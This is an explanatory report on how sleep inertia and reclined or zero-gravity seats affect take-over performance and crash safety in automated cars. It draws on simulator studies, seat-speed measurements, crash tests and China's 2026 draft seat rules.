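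Caffeine has had more consistent results, reducing sleep inertia in all five studies that Fischer and colleagues reviewed, although none of them involved driving. In one, people who took 200 milligrams just before a 30-minute night nap showed no impairment on waking, perhaps partly because they slept about ten minutes less. Caffeine gum chewed on waking took 6 to 12 minutes to work, which is too slow for an urgent take-over request but fast enough for a planned motorway exit.

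The evidence on sound and light is weaker. In one study, loud noise on waking removed the effects of sleep inertia on mental performance. Light often makes people feel less sleepy, but its effect on performance is inconsistent, which could be dangerous if drivers take over sooner because they feel more alert. Colley and colleagues compared an alarm with light that faded in over 5 or 20 seconds and found no difference in performance afterwards, but only 14 of their 45 participants had fallen asleep, so the experiment was very unlikely to detect one. The Fraunhofer researchers favour seat vibration combined with sound, which may startle people less than a shrill alarm, but a gentler awakening does not necessarily shorten the inertia.

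### When a nap makes the trip safer

The argument for allowing sleep is that a driver who stays awake may be tired when they have to take over. Wörle, Metz and colleagues (2021), in *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, compared 61 people on a ten-minute manual drive when alert, when sleepy and after sleep. Drivers kept their lane and speed less steadily when sleepy or just after sleep than when alert. After sleep, their lane keeping recovered quickly, and they drove more slowly, which may have compensated for their impairment. Sleepy drivers did not slow down, and their driving got worse.

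Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep in automated driving*, also found that sleepy drivers' performance got steadily worse, while that of drivers with sleep inertia stayed fairly constant at a low level. The evidence that a nap stops the decline is therefore stronger than the evidence that it quickly restores good driving.

A nap helps most when the driver is already tired and still has a long way to drive manually. On an hour-long manual stretch, the driver can get through the sleep inertia and benefit from the nap for most of the drive, but a five-minute drive through town may end before the benefit begins. A rested driver has little to gain and may still wake up groggy. The car must be able to handle the whole automated stretch alone, wake the driver early enough and stop safely if the driver is not fit to continue. Those conditions rule out naps at Level 2 and Level 3. A tired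 driver in such a car can get the same benefit by parking and sleeping.

### A wake-up call before a motorway exit

Suppose a Level 4 car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 2 kilometres a minute, with its driver asleep, and it cannot drive itself beyond a certain exit. At that speed, it has to wake the driver 2 kilometres before the exit for every minute the driver needs to take over.

| Stage | Cautious plan | Short plan |
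| --- | --- | --- |
| Wake the driver, repeating the alarm if necessary | 1 min | 1 min |
| Let the inertia fade | 20 min | 5 min |
| Keep a reserve for stopping if the driver is not fit | 3 min | 3 min |
| Total | 24 min | 9 min |
| Distance before the exit | 48 km | 18 km |

The 20 minutes in the cautious plan come from aviation. The short plan allows only for the three to five minutes in which lane keeping was clearly impaired in Wörle's experiments. Both plans allow enough time for the slowest of the nine Fraunhofer participants, who took 3.5 minutes. The one minute for waking and the three-minute reserve are assumptions, and the reserve depends on the road. If the last rest area is 10 kilometres before the exit, the car must decide at least five minutes before the exit whether to stop there, which adds two minutes to either plan.

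Drivers would probably prefer to be woken only shortly before they have to take over. In a survey of 280 people about sleeping in automated cars, *The Potential of Napping in Automated Driving and User Preferences* (2026), those who wanted to wake before the end of the automated drive asked for 7.7 minutes' notice on average, and half of them wanted five minutes or less. Participants expected to be fit to drive 6.8 minutes after waking on a commute and 11.1 minutes after waking on a holiday trip. These estimates are probably optimistic for someone who is short of sleep.

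On a 40-minute automated commute, the cautious plan leaves 16 minutes before the alarm. A driver who takes ten minutes to fall asleep would get six minutes of sleep, which is hardly worthwhile. The short plan allows about 21 minutes of sleep, long enough to reach N2 and wake with worse sleep inertia. Neither plan is attractive, so a carmaker could reasonably offer commuters rest but not sleep.

A driver has plenty of time to sleep on a six-hour overnight trip, but waking 20 minutes before the exit may not leave enough time to recover. If the time constants for a full night's sleep apply, the driver could still feel more than a third of the initial grogginess at the exit. Parking at a rest area and letting the driver decide when to continue would remove the deadline, though the driver could still underestimate the grogginess.

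Whichever plan the car follows, it has to check that the driver stays awake after the alarm, since 15 minutes of waiting made some of Hirsch's participants tired. It should also time the alarm by the minutes left before the exit, not the kilometres, and use the earliest likely arrival. If it delayed the alarm because of a forecast traffic jam that then cleared, the driver would have less time to recover than planned before reaching the exit.

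## What a reclined seat does to sleep and to the take-over

Drivers who are allowed to rest will usually want to lean back. Leaning back makes it easier to fall asleep and moves the hands, feet and eyes out of position for driving, even if the driver stays awake. A motorized seat can return the driver upright within seconds, but it does not reduce sleep inertia. Anyone judging a reclining seat therefore needs evidence on how it affects both sleep and posture.

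### How far people lean back

Researchers measure torso and backrest angles from vertical, so 0 degrees is upright and 90 degrees is flat. In a normal driving posture, the driver's torso angle is about 25 degrees. The backrest angle is roughly the same as long as the driver's back rests against it.

In *Driver's Non-Driving Postures in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, Yang (2021) had 16 people settle into position for various activities in a mock-up car. Their torso angle averaged 16 degrees for working, 38 for watching a film and 61 for sleeping. The mock-up had an ordinary driver's seat, so people might lean further back in a seat built for rest.

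Leaning back also changes what the driver can see. If the eyes are 70 centimetres from the hip joint and the head stays in line with the trunk, reclining from 25 to 38 degrees lowers the eyes by 8 centimetres and moves them back by 14. At 60 degrees they are 28 centimetres lower and 31 further back than at 25, and the dashboard probably hides most of the road unless the driver sits up.

### Sleep at different seat angles

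In 2018, Roach and colleagues recorded people's sleep on backrests at 20, 40 and 87 degrees. *Sleep quality and comfort in fully automated vehicles* (Caballero-Bruno, Lingelbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that sleep improved as the backrest went down, but that the results at 40 and 87 degrees did not differ significantly. A seat can therefore make sleep easier without going flat. The four production driver's seats that Yang measured all recline past 40 degrees, so ordinary cars already offer much of this benefit and carry much of the risk that comes with it.

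Researchers from Volkswagen and the University of Las Palmas de Gran Canaria compared two deeper positions, reclined (60 degrees) and flat (87 degrees), using a prototype seat in the back of a van. For the first experiment, reported in *The effect of seating recline on sleep quality, comfort and pressure distribution* (Caballero-Bruno, Wohllebe and colleagues, 2022), they drove 40 people round a test track at 30 km/h for 90 minutes in the evening or at night. Half had the reclined seat and half the flat one, and afterwards the participants drew a timeline of when they thought they had slept. In the 2023 experiment, twelve people each spent four hours in both positions in a parked van with recorded road noise, while electrodes recorded their sleep.

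| | Moving van, 60° | Moving van, 87° | Parked van, 60° | Parked van, 87° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time asleep | 49 min | 53 min* | 173 min | 156 min |
| Time to fall asleep | 20 min | 26 min* | 15 min | 11 min |
| Time awake after first falling asleep | 22 min | 12 min* | 53 min | 74 min |
| Share of sleep that was deep (N3) | Not recorded | Not recorded | 20% | 26% |

\* Leaves out three people who reported no sleep.

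None of these differences is statistically significant, and for all three times the difference was reversed between the two experiments. Caballero-Bruno and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the flat seat was the most effective for sleeping in a moving vehicle. However, all three people who reported no sleep had the flat seat. Counting them as zero lowers its average from 53 minutes to 45, below the reclined seat's average. In the parked van, nine of the 12 people preferred lying flat, although they slept no longer that way.

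The difference in deep sleep (N3) came close to significance and deserves a larger study, because sleep inertia is usually worst after N3. If flat seats produce more N3, drivers would rest better but be groggier on waking. This would matter more for long sleeps than for short naps, because even the quickest person in the parked van took 20 minutes to reach N3, and the averages were 73 minutes at 60 degrees and 50 minutes at 87 degrees. These volunteers were young and not short of sleep, and a tired driver would probably reach N3 sooner.

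### Taking over at 24 and 38 degrees

Yang and two colleagues put 32 people in a simulator for a 40-minute Level 3 drive to measure how posture affects awake drivers. Each person took over once in each of four postures, which combined a torso angle of 24 or 38 degrees with bent or more outstretched legs. Between take-overs, they did a memory task.

Drivers took an average of 1.53 seconds to get their hands on the wheel with the seat at 24 degrees and 1.68 seconds at 38. Peak braking averaged 3.89 metres per second squared at 24 degrees and 5.08 at 38. Stretching the legs made no significant difference, provided the pedals stayed within reach. Nobody crashed, but two-thirds of the drivers found it very hard to take over when they were leaning back with the seat moved away from the wheel.

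At 130 km/h, a car travels 5.4 metres in the extra 0.15 seconds, and it can make up for this by sending the take-over request slightly earlier. The harder braking is more worrying because the situation was simple and did not call for it. Yang takes it as a sign that drivers acted before they understood the scene. Reclined drivers felt far from the controls, which seems to have made them hurry to reach the wheel and pedals before looking properly at the road.

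Hard braking also endangers the traffic behind. Suppose a following driver is travelling at the same speed and starts to brake two seconds after the car in front. If the car in front brakes at 3.89 m/s², the gap has shrunk by 8 metres when the following driver starts to brake, and the following car is closing at 28 km/h. At 5.08 m/s², the gap has shrunk by 10 metres and the closing speed is 37 km/h.

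A later experiment by Yang makes the braking result less certain. In it, 44 people took over at a 40-degree recline with a similar obstacle ahead. When the seat stayed reclined, only seven of them braked, and the rest steered round the obstacle. They had practised two take-overs beforehand, while the earlier group had practised one, so some of the hard braking in the earlier experiment may have been a beginner's reaction, which owners with little practice may share. The later experiment had no upright drivers for comparison, so it cannot show whether recline makes people brake harder.

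### From 10 to 70 degrees

Yang next studied body movement almost in isolation. In a laboratory with a seat, wheel and pedals but no traffic, 27 people started from torso angles of 10, 30, 50 and 70 degrees. They knew a signal would sound within about 15 seconds. When it did, they had to grasp the wheel, turn it 90 degrees and brake hard, as fast as possible. Cameras tracked markers on their bodies.

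| Torso angle | Hand on the wheel | Turn completed | Forward speed of the trunk when the hand arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10° | 0.69 s | 1.16 s | None (slight backward movement) |
| 30° | 0.72 s | 1.19 s | 24° per second |
| 50° | 0.78 s | 1.31 s | 76° per second |
| 70° | 0.95 s | 1.52 s | 95° per second |

These times are close to the minimum for an alert person, and a driver on the road would need longer. Even from 70 degrees, people had a hand on the wheel in under a second because they threw themselves forward. The time to touch the wheel does not capture how they moved or steered. From 50 degrees, their trunks were still swinging forward quickly when they began to steer. Some people missed the wheel at first, and others pulled on it so hard that they steered wrongly. People's hips slid along the seat by an average of 8 centimetres from 70 degrees and 2 centimetres from 10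 degrees.

Yang concludes that there is a critical torso angle between 30 and 50 degrees. Times at 10 and 30 degrees did not differ significantly, while those at 50 and 70 were longer and people found the movement more demanding. Yang tested no angle between 30 and 50, so the experiment cannot show where in that range the effects begin. There may be no sharp threshold, since the delay in reaching the wheel grew by 0.03, 0.06 and 0.17 seconds from one angle to the next, which looks more like a curve that gets steadily steeper.

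The real limit may be lower than these results suggest. Participants tried the torso angles in increasing order, so practice may have hidden some of the delay at 50 and 70 degrees. In the simulator, drivers already did worse at 38 degrees than at 24. Yang accepts that the critical angle in real traffic could be below 30 degrees.

In the tracking data, the right hand stayed close to a flat, sloping plane as it moved to the wheel. Yang recommends keeping about 7 centimetres clear above and below that plane. A folding laptop table or a cup holder in that space could block the hand.

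### A seat that raises itself

Yang then built a seat that starts to rise and slide forward when the take-over request sounds. It was a Mercedes S-Class driver's seat whose motors ran at 16 volts instead of the usual 12 to make it move faster.

In an ordinary reclined seat, the driver starts to sit up only after noticing the request and realizing they have to drive. They are often still working out the situation while holding their trunk upright without support. The self-raising seat starts moving the driver's body while they are still noticing the alarm. When they first look at the road, after about a second, the backrest has risen 5 of the 15 degrees it has to cover. The driver therefore sits up and works out the scene at the same time, and the seat's movement serves as an extra signal.

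Forty-four drivers tested the seat's self-raising function. They lay at 40 degrees and did a memory task. A truck ahead changed lanes and revealed a broken-down car 200 metres away, which they would reach in six seconds at 120 km/h. Each driver took over once with the function on and once with it off.

| Average | Seat stays reclined | Seat rises | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
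| Hand on the wheel | 1.53 s | 1.43 s | Yes |
| Foot on a pedal | 1.89 s | 1.67 s | Yes |
| Take-over time | 2.12 s | 2.06 s | No |
| Time until the car left the blocked lane | 3.97 s | 3.89 s | No |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.35 s | 2.56 s | Yes |

The last row shows, for the most dangerous moment before the car left the lane, how long it would have taken to hit the obstacle at its current speed. The gain of 0.21 seconds equals 7 metres of travel at 120 km/h. The seat got drivers into position sooner and left them slightly more room, but they did not start steering or braking measurably earlier.

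The evidence for even these gains is modest. If the seat had no effect, each of the three significant results would still occur by chance about one time in 25. Yang compared eight measures of timing and driving, and none of the three results would remain significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. Drivers' opinions were much clearer, with 68 per cent finding taking over easier when the seat rose and 84 per cent finding it more comfortable.

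Video showed a benefit of raising the seat that does not appear in the averages. When the seat stayed down, six drivers pulled themselves forward by the steering wheel before they began steering, which is risky at 120 km/h. Nobody did this when the seat rose. About two-thirds of drivers sat up faster than the seat and waited for it to catch up. The seat took 3.1 seconds on average to reach 25 degrees, which was about a second after drivers had begun to steer or brake but before most of them changed lanes. In a more urgent situation, they might have had to swerve while the seat was still moving.

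### How long the seat takes to come up

The return time is the angle the backrest has to cover divided by its speed. Yang measured this speed in four production seats from cars no newer than 2018, each occupied by a 75-kilogram driver. The table gives the time needed to return to 25 degrees, calculated from those speeds.

| Seat | Speed | From 40° | From 60° | From 87° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
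| Audi A8 | 2.25° per second | 6.7 s | 15.6 s | 27.6 s |
| Porsche Panamera | 2.83° per second | 5.3 s | 12.4 s | 21.9 s |
| Tesla Model X | 3.59° per second | 4.2 s | 9.7 s | 17.3 s |
| Mercedes S-class | 3.86° per second | 3.9 s | 9.1 s | 16.1 s |
| Yang's modified seat | 5.28° per second | 2.8 s | 6.6 s | 11.7 s |

The figures for 60 and 87 degrees are extrapolated, because none of these seats reclines that far. They are probably too low. Gravity resists the motor about one and a half times as much when the driver is nearly flat as it does at 40 degrees, so the seat would start slowly. Yang's seat also took slightly longer in the simulator than expected from its measured speed.

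At 130 km/h, a car travels between 330 and 560 metres while a production seat rises from 60 degrees to upright. If the driver has 10 seconds to take over, the fastest of the four seats would be upright at about the deadline and the slowest well after it. An alert driver can sit up before the seat does, but then has to steer without back support. The 45-degree seat in Tomzig and colleagues' nap experiment would need 5 to 9 seconds to rise at production speeds, which fits within the 30 seconds they allowed.

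Sliding the seat forward may take longer than raising the backrest. The production seats slid forward at 13 to 19 millimetres per second, so a seat that has moved back 20 centimetres to make room for the legs needs 10 to 15 seconds to return. If both motors run at once, the slower movement sets the total time.

A faster motor would help, but raising the backrest from 60 degrees within 3.1 seconds would require a speed of more than 11 degrees per second, about twice that of the modified seat. Yang warns that stronger movements could startle drivers or push them into parts of the interior. Raising the seat early avoids the problem, but only when the hand-over is planned.

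### Feet, arms and seats that turn

Foot and arm position may matter more than backrest angle when a driver has to respond suddenly. In *Effect of Driver Posture on Driving Characteristics* (2018), Suzuki, Gokan and colleagues in Japan tested 30 combinations of backrest angle, seat position, foot position and arm position. Drivers had to respond when a truck dropped its cargo in front of them. Foot position had the strongest effect on how soon they braked, and resting the chin on the hands had the strongest effect on how soon they steered.

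*Driving Behavior during Takeover Request of Autonomous Vehicle* (2022) shows that foot position can have a large effect on the take-over. Twenty young men in a simulator at Tokyo's Shibaura Institute of Technology had 5.5 seconds to avoid a box that had fallen from a truck. They faced either forward or towards the passenger seat, with their feet in one of three positions.

| Foot position | Foot on brake, facing forward | Foot on brake, facing sideways | Hand on wheel, facing forward | Hand on wheel, facing sideways |
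| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both feet on the floor | 0.80 s | 1.03 s | 0.94 s | 1.20 s |
| Right foot tucked under the left leg | 1.22 s | 1.47 s | 1.01 s | 1.29 s |
| Both legs crossed on the seat | 1.52 s | 1.69 s | 1.19 s | 1.51 s |

Sitting cross-legged delayed drivers' foot response by 0.72 seconds, or 20 metres at the test speed of 100 km/h. That is nearly five times the delay Yang found in hand response at 38 degrees. The two results are compatible, because Yang's simulator drivers could always reach the pedals. They suggest that a rule covering only the backrest would miss the larger delay caused by leg position. A leg rest that lifts both feet off the floor might cause a similar delay, although neither Japanese experiment tested that.

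Some designers want to turn the seat as well as recline it. *Parametrizing an attention-guiding seating concept for conditionally automated driving* describes a seat from RWTH Aachen University that turns the driver slightly towards the middle of the car during automated driving and back towards the wheel at a take-over request. The movement is meant to alert drivers whose eyes and ears are occupied, for example by a film. Thirteen experts tried turns of 5 to 20 degrees about three pivot points. With the best pivot, a 15-degree turn scored 4.5 out of 5 as a take-over signal. The study did not measure take-over times, so the safety benefit is still a hypothesis. Yang cites an experiment by Cao, Tang and Sun in which drivers who faced backwards took 1.5 seconds longer to take over.

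### Recline and sleep together

Yang's results probably understate the harm because the test conditions were favourable. All the participants were awake. The first simulator had three screens and no door panels or interior trim, so reclined drivers could see the road unusually well. It also did not move, which made it easy to stay upright without support. The simulator for the self-raising seat had no seat belts, and Yang suspects that a tight belt could stop a reclined driver from sitting up. In both simulator experiments, drivers could avoid the obstacle with a simple lane change. However, the ordinary seats may have exaggerated the harm, since they supported reclined drivers poorly and a purpose-built seat might do better.

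Being awake is the most important of these conditions because recline can affect the take-over in two ways. It directly slows the driver's physical response, and it makes the driver more likely to be asleep when the request comes. Yang's experiments measure only the direct delay, which is a few tenths of a second at most. Waking from sleep causes a much longer delay. Tomzig's drivers took 16.4 seconds on average.

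To find out how recline and sleep together affect the take-over, researchers would have to test drivers who are awake and upright, awake and reclined, woken while upright, and woken while reclined. None of the experiments above covers all four conditions. Yang varied recline but kept everyone awake, and the Volkswagen researchers recorded sleep at two angles but didn't ask anyone to drive. Tomzig varied sleep but kept the recline at 45 degrees.

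One experiment from outside driving suggests that reclining and sleep inertia together could impair drivers more than the sum of their separate effects. Yang cites this experiment, in which Muehlhan and colleagues had people do a memory task either sitting or lying down. Those who had slept badly beforehand reacted more slowly when lying down, but not when sitting. They were tired but had not just woken up, so the finding may not apply to sleep inertia.

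The two delays could also overlap. If a driver needs ten seconds to recover from sleep and the seat needs nine to rise, the recline adds nothing to the take-over time as long as both start at the alarm. Without measurements, a cautious designer would assume that the driver starts to recover only once the seat is upright. In a Level 4 car that wakes its occupant nine or more minutes before an exit, this assumption adds less than half a minute. With a 10-second time budget at Level 3, a production seat at 60 degrees would leave the driver less than a second after it had risen.

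## Deciding which seats and cabin features to allow, and when

A driver who leans far back may take over late or badly, and is less protected in a crash. A reclined passenger faces only the second risk. Carmakers sell reclining seats mainly for comfort, often in cars that the driver must constantly supervise. Designers and regulators therefore have to decide who may recline, how far, and at which level of automation.

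### What carmakers sell, and for whom

"Zero-gravity" seats recline the backrest and raise the cushion and a leg rest until the occupant is half lying down, with the knees roughly level with the heart. Huang (2026), in *Zero-Gravity Seat Boom in China’s Auto Market Sparks Safety Debate*, reports that 32 models in China had such seats in 2022 and 117 in 2024. A J.D. Power consultant quoted in 贝壳财经's *行驶中使用它，重伤风险翻4.4倍！这功能真别乱用* (2026) now puts the number at 150 to 200. The seats first appeared in cars costing more than 300,000 yuan (about $44,000), and some cars at a third of that price now have them.

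AutoTechInsight's *High-recline "zero-gravity" seats face new safety test requirements in mainland China* gives the maximum recline of zero-gravity seats as 140 to 160 degrees. If measured from horizontal, that is 50 to 70 degrees from vertical, which is close to the 61 degrees people chose for sleeping in Yang's mock-up and well beyond the 40 degrees at which Yang's drivers took over in simulated traffic.

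Carmakers fit zero-gravity seats for the front passenger and in the second row, and some offer one for the driver. 贝壳财经 found a promotion that included a free driver's version worth 8,500 yuan (about $1,250).

Swivel seats and seats that fold into a bed are also on sale. The front seats of the Zeekr Mix, a Chinese family car launched in 2024, can turn to face the second row. Retracting steering wheels have mostly appeared in concept cars. In Volvo's Concept 26 of 2015, for example, the wheel drew back, the driver's seat reclined and a large screen emerged from the dashboard.

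### Why people want to lean back, and how far

Zero-gravity seats are most useful in parked cars. A tired driver should stop and sleep, and a seat that makes a 20-minute nap at a service area more comfortable gives them a reason to stop. Several owners told 贝壳财经 that they liked the seat for these naps. Others hardly used it, complaining of poor neck and back support.

Few people seem to need a deep recline while travelling. Huxiu's *车企装睡与糊弄的账，该结了* (2026) cites J.D. Power research in which lying flat during travel accounted for under 1 per cent of use. A car executive told Huxiu that companies fit the seats anyway because their competitors do. But this figure comes from cars that somebody has to drive or supervise, and demand could be much higher in a car that lets everyone sleep.

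Some research has found that a reclined backrest reduces motion sickness, which would help anyone who reads or watches a film in a moving car. But owners in both Chinese reports said that lying down in an electric car made them feel worse. They may have been lying much flatter than the people in the research, or had less of a view outside.

How far people lean back depends on what they are doing. Yang surveyed 122 people to link activities with postures, and people in the mock-up leaned back only 38 degrees to watch a film. Designers can therefore start from the permitted activities when deciding how far a seat should recline. For example, a Level 3 driver who is allowed to watch a film but not to sleep doesn't need a seat that reclines to 60 degrees.

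A mock-up cannot show how people feel when the car is moving. *Drivers' overall comfort experiences of reclined positions in a passenger car* (Makris, Muthumani and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 29 people on a Swedish test track. The researchers came from Chalmers University of Technology and Autoliv, which makes seat belts and airbags. The car drove itself at up to 30 km/h, and participants knew they would never have to take over in an emergency.

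Before the ride, participants chose a reclined position for a motorway trip of two to three hours, and the average was 42 degrees. After two laps they could change it, and the average fell to 38 degrees. Those who were happy with their view of the road had chosen 37 degrees on average, while those who were unhappy with it had chosen 53. Participants also rated the reclined position as less safe than sitting upright. Most could imagine reclining on a motorway, but almost nobody wanted to do so in a city.

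People who had no driving duties still wanted to see the traffic and be able to reach the wheel, but this may wear off. One participant said they would trust the car after a hundred such rides, and Volvo drivers in the Pilot Assist study relaxed within weeks. People preferred 38 degrees after eight minutes of reclined travel on an empty track, and regular users may want to lean further.

### The cabin as a signal

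A car that changes automation level during a trip has to make clear each time whether the driver must still watch the road. A symbol or a coloured light can do this, but a driver can miss or misread it. Changes to the cabin would be harder to overlook. While the driver has to supervise, the seat would stay locked upright, the wheel within reach and the video screen off. When the car no longer needed supervision, the wheel would draw back, the screen would come on and the seat would unlock. The cabin would reverse these changes before the driver had to supervise or drive again.

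Reclining seats and other rest features can signal that the driver no longer needs to supervise only if they are unavailable at other times. If the seat reclines at Level 2 as well as Level 4, drivers can't tell their role from its position, and a cabin arranged for rest may lead them to think that rest is safe.

It is plausible that people infer their role from what the car lets them do, but the evidence is indirect. Super Cruise users' comfort with not watching the road fits this idea, but it could equally reflect who buys the car. In the Chalmers interviews, a few people said that lying back made them give up control and stop looking out for other cars. The Aachen swivelling seat is meant to signal a take-over, but its designers did not measure whether it helped drivers.

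None of these studies tested whether cabin changes help drivers know their role. Researchers could test this by moving people from Level 4 to Level 2 within one trip, with and without the cabin changes, and recording how soon they start watching the road. They would also have to consider equipment failures, such as a steering wheel that jams in its retracted position and leaves even a willing driver unable to drive.

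Rules on screens can miss this distinction. etnet's *《中國要聞》汽車安全技術新國標* (2025) describes a Chinese draft rule that would stop displays at the front of the cabin from playing entertainment video or games above 10 km/h. That is sensible at Level 2, but at Level 3 watching a film on a fixed screen is one of the better things a driver can do, because the film leaves the driver's hands free, may help the driver stay awake, and can stop as soon as the car issues a take-over request. A limit based on speed alone would block the film at Level 3 too, and the driver would be left with a hand-held phone.

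### What a crash does to someone lying back

In a frontal crash, the car stops and the occupant keeps moving until something restrains them. A lap belt is supposed to lie low across the front of the hip bones, which are strong enough to take the load. The torso then folds forward into the shoulder belt and the airbag.

Leaning back rolls the pelvis backwards, so in a crash the lap belt can slip over the hip bones onto the belly. The hips then slide forward under the belt, which crash researchers call submarining, and the belt presses on the internal organs and the lower spine. The shoulder belt is also less effective, because in most cars it runs from the pillar beside the seat and no longer lies against the chest when the backrest reclines. The airbags are in the wrong place too, because engineers position them for an upright person, whose head is higher and much closer to the steering wheel.

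Reclining also makes more of the car's deceleration act along the trunk, pressing the upper body down onto the pelvis. This share equals the sine of the torso angle, so it rises from 42 per cent at 25 degrees to 62 per cent at 38 and 87 per cent at 60. These figures apply only to the first moments of the crash, before the body changes position, but they help explain why so many of the reported injuries are to the lower back.

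The most widely quoted measurements come from tests that the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute and the Chinese carmakers' association published in April 2025. People's Daily reports that the risk of serious injury was 4.4 times as high in the zero-gravity posture as in a normal one, and the risk of severe or life-threatening injury 5.2 times as high. The press reports omit the risk in the normal posture, so readers can't tell how large the absolute increase is. A 2 per cent risk of serious injury for upright occupants would mean about 9 per cent for reclined ones, while a 15 per cent risk would mean 66 per cent.

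Even so, the multiplier helps compare the effect of posture during a crash with that of a slower take-over. Suppose reclining makes an awake driver 20 per cent more likely to crash (an invented figure). The risk of serious injury then rises 5.3-fold, and nearly all of the increase comes from posture. For a driver asleep at Level 2 or 3, the chance of crashing could rise so much that both factors matter.

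Some other figures are less useful. Huang quotes an expert at the institute as saying that serious and critical injuries made up over 70 per cent of "injury values", while Huxiu credits a similar figure to ZF Lifetec, a German maker of safety systems. Neither explains what total the percentage refers to. ZF Lifetec also says that a 50 km/h crash in a fully reclined seat causes spinal injury comparable to that from jumping off a five-storey building. An object dropped from 10 metres lands at 50 km/h, so the comparison partly reflects the crash speed, which is the same for someone sitting upright.

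Mounting the belt on the seat keeps it close to a reclined body, but this may not be enough to protect the occupant. *Analysis of Occupants' Responses in Frontal Sled Tests* describes six tests with a crash dummy on a rigid seat with a built-in belt, in four postures from standard to zero-gravity. As the backrest was lowered, the dummy's head bent further relative to its trunk, the load on its neck rose, and the shoulder belt made abnormal contact with the neck. At least two of the postures were tested only once, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

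The current THOR frontal-crash dummy was built for upright seats and may give misleading results in reclined ones. *High Biofidelity Modification of Thoracolumbar Structure in THOR Model for Reclined Occupant* (2026) compares it with a computer model of the human body checked against tests on donated bodies. When reclined, the dummy's spine bends too little and its pelvis rolls back too far. A pelvis that rolls back tends to slip under the belt, so the dummy might submarine when a person would not. The stiff spine could also distort the measured loads on the back. A carmaker therefore needs more than a pass with the standard dummy to show that its reclined seat is safe.

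Evidence from real crashes is limited. La Nación's *Un estudio internacional identificó los riesgos de manejar* describes an analysis of 230 frontal crashes in China between 2011 and 2024, in which backrest angles above 110 degrees were associated with more severe and fatal injuries. Measured from horizontal, 110 degrees is only 20 degrees from vertical, more upright than a normal driving posture. If the researchers measured from a tilted seat cushion, it could be about 35 degrees from vertical. Either way, the result is weak evidence about seats at 60 degrees. The analysis looked for combinations of factors, including high speed and being overweight, and cannot separate the seat's effect from the effects of those factors.

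### Ways to limit recline, and what each costs

| Choice | Problems that remain | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock the seat upright while the car moves | Drivers can still fall asleep | Nobody can lie back on the move, including passengers if the lock covers them |
| Cap the angle | Drivers can still fall asleep; some extra crash risk | No deep recline, even when the car needs no driver |
| Tie recline to the automation level in use | A sudden return to a lower level | The seat has to move at each change of level |
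| Raise the seat before the automated stretch ends | Unplanned take-overs; sleep inertia | Less time to rest |
| Remove the driving role | Crash injuries | The car can go only where it can drive itself |

A seat lock should act on the measured angle of the backrest, however the occupant set it, because blocking only the one-touch mode leaves other ways to recline. 贝壳财经's reporters tried cars from Li Auto, Deepal, Wey, Denza and other brands, and found that one-touch zero-gravity mode did not work in Drive, but they could still adjust the seat angle with a button or the screen. A Changan engineer told them that occupants can start zero-gravity mode only before setting off, which could mean that someone who reclines before then stays reclined. In China National Radio's *汽车零重力座椅热销 舒适与安全该如何兼顾？* (2026), a salesman said that the rules forbid using zero-gravity seats on the move. He had tried them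 and found that the driver's seat was locked, but the others could still recline under some conditions.

The car also needs a way to handle a seat that is already reclined. An industry analyst suggested to 贝壳财经 that seats should return upright automatically above, for example, 20 km/h. One owner said that returning the seat takes about 10 seconds, so a car that accelerates briskly could be travelling much faster than that before the occupant is upright. Keeping the car in Park until the seat is upright avoids this, but means a short wait.

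A seat that moves by itself can also trap someone. After an accident involving a child, Hyundai recalled about 68,000 Palisades in North America this year because their power seats could fail to detect a person. The risk is greatest in the second row, where children sit and the driver may not see them.

The evidence supports capping recline somewhere below 40 degrees. According to Yang, taking over gets clearly harder at some angle between 30 and 50 degrees, or possibly below 30 in real traffic. The Chalmers participants settled at 38, so a cap near that angle would barely reduce comfort for awake drivers. A cap keeps the driver closer to the controls and the belt closer to the body. Drowsiness needs a separate remedy, because Roach's participants slept about as well at 40 degrees as lying flat.

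Drivers get the most from the automation if the allowed recline depends on the level in use. The seat would stay upright at Level 2, recline a little at Level 3 and recline further at Level 4. At Level 3, the seat must be able to return upright well within the takeover time budget. With a 10-second budget, the production seats Yang measured could do that from 40 degrees but not from 60, though the slowest would have little margin even from 40. A traffic-jam system that works only up to 60 km/h may switch off and on several times in an hour. A driver whose seat rises each time will probably leave it upright, which would do no harm.

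Raising the seat early is easy when the hand-over is planned. At 120 km/h, a seat that needs 16 seconds must start rising about 530 metres before the point where the driver has to be upright. Raising it just before a crash is much harder. In October 2025, the seat maker Adient announced a seat developed with Autoliv. It is meant to do this using high-speed motors and warnings from the car's sensors. If the car detects the crash two seconds ahead, the backrest must move at 17.5 degrees per second to get from 60 to 25 degrees in time, more than three times the speed of Yang's modified seat. At Yang's speed, the backrest would still be at 49 degrees on impact.

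Adient's seat also has protection for crashes that the car does not detect in time: a built-in belt, a cushion that collapses to absorb energy, an airbag under the pelvis and another beside the head. Adient says a major carmaker will use the seat in a high-volume model, but its announcement includes no injury measurements. Changing a seat to reduce the risk of one injury can also increase the risk of another. Tilting the cushion up at the front holds the hips back and reduces the load on the spine, but beyond a certain point it increases the load on the chest.

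If the car has no driving role for a person, as in a robotaxi, the occupant never has to sit up in time to take over. But another car can still hit it, and a reclined occupant is in as bad a position for a crash as in any other car. So even at Level 4, a deeply reclined seat needs restraints that work in that posture.

### China's draft rules

China has gone furthest towards regulating these seats, with two overlapping sets of rules. Its existing seat standard, GB 15083, covers the strength of seats and their mountings. A researcher at North China University of Technology told China National Radio that carmakers had exploited a gap by testing zero-gravity seats as ordinary seats.

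On 26 May 2026 the industry ministry published a draft revision. Reuters quotes its warning that in a semi-reclined seat "occupant safety in a collision may not be guaranteed" (*China takes aim at ‘zero-gravity’ seats in EV draft safety rules*, The Straits Times, 2026). Earlier that month, Huang had reported that the revision was expected to set maximum angles for use while driving and to require built-in belts or other dedicated restraints. Comments closed in July, and on 2 November the ministry published the version for final approval for comment, along with four other standards, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部公开征求《汽车座椅、座椅固定装置及头枕强度要求和试验方法》等5项强制性国家标准（报批稿）意见* (2026).

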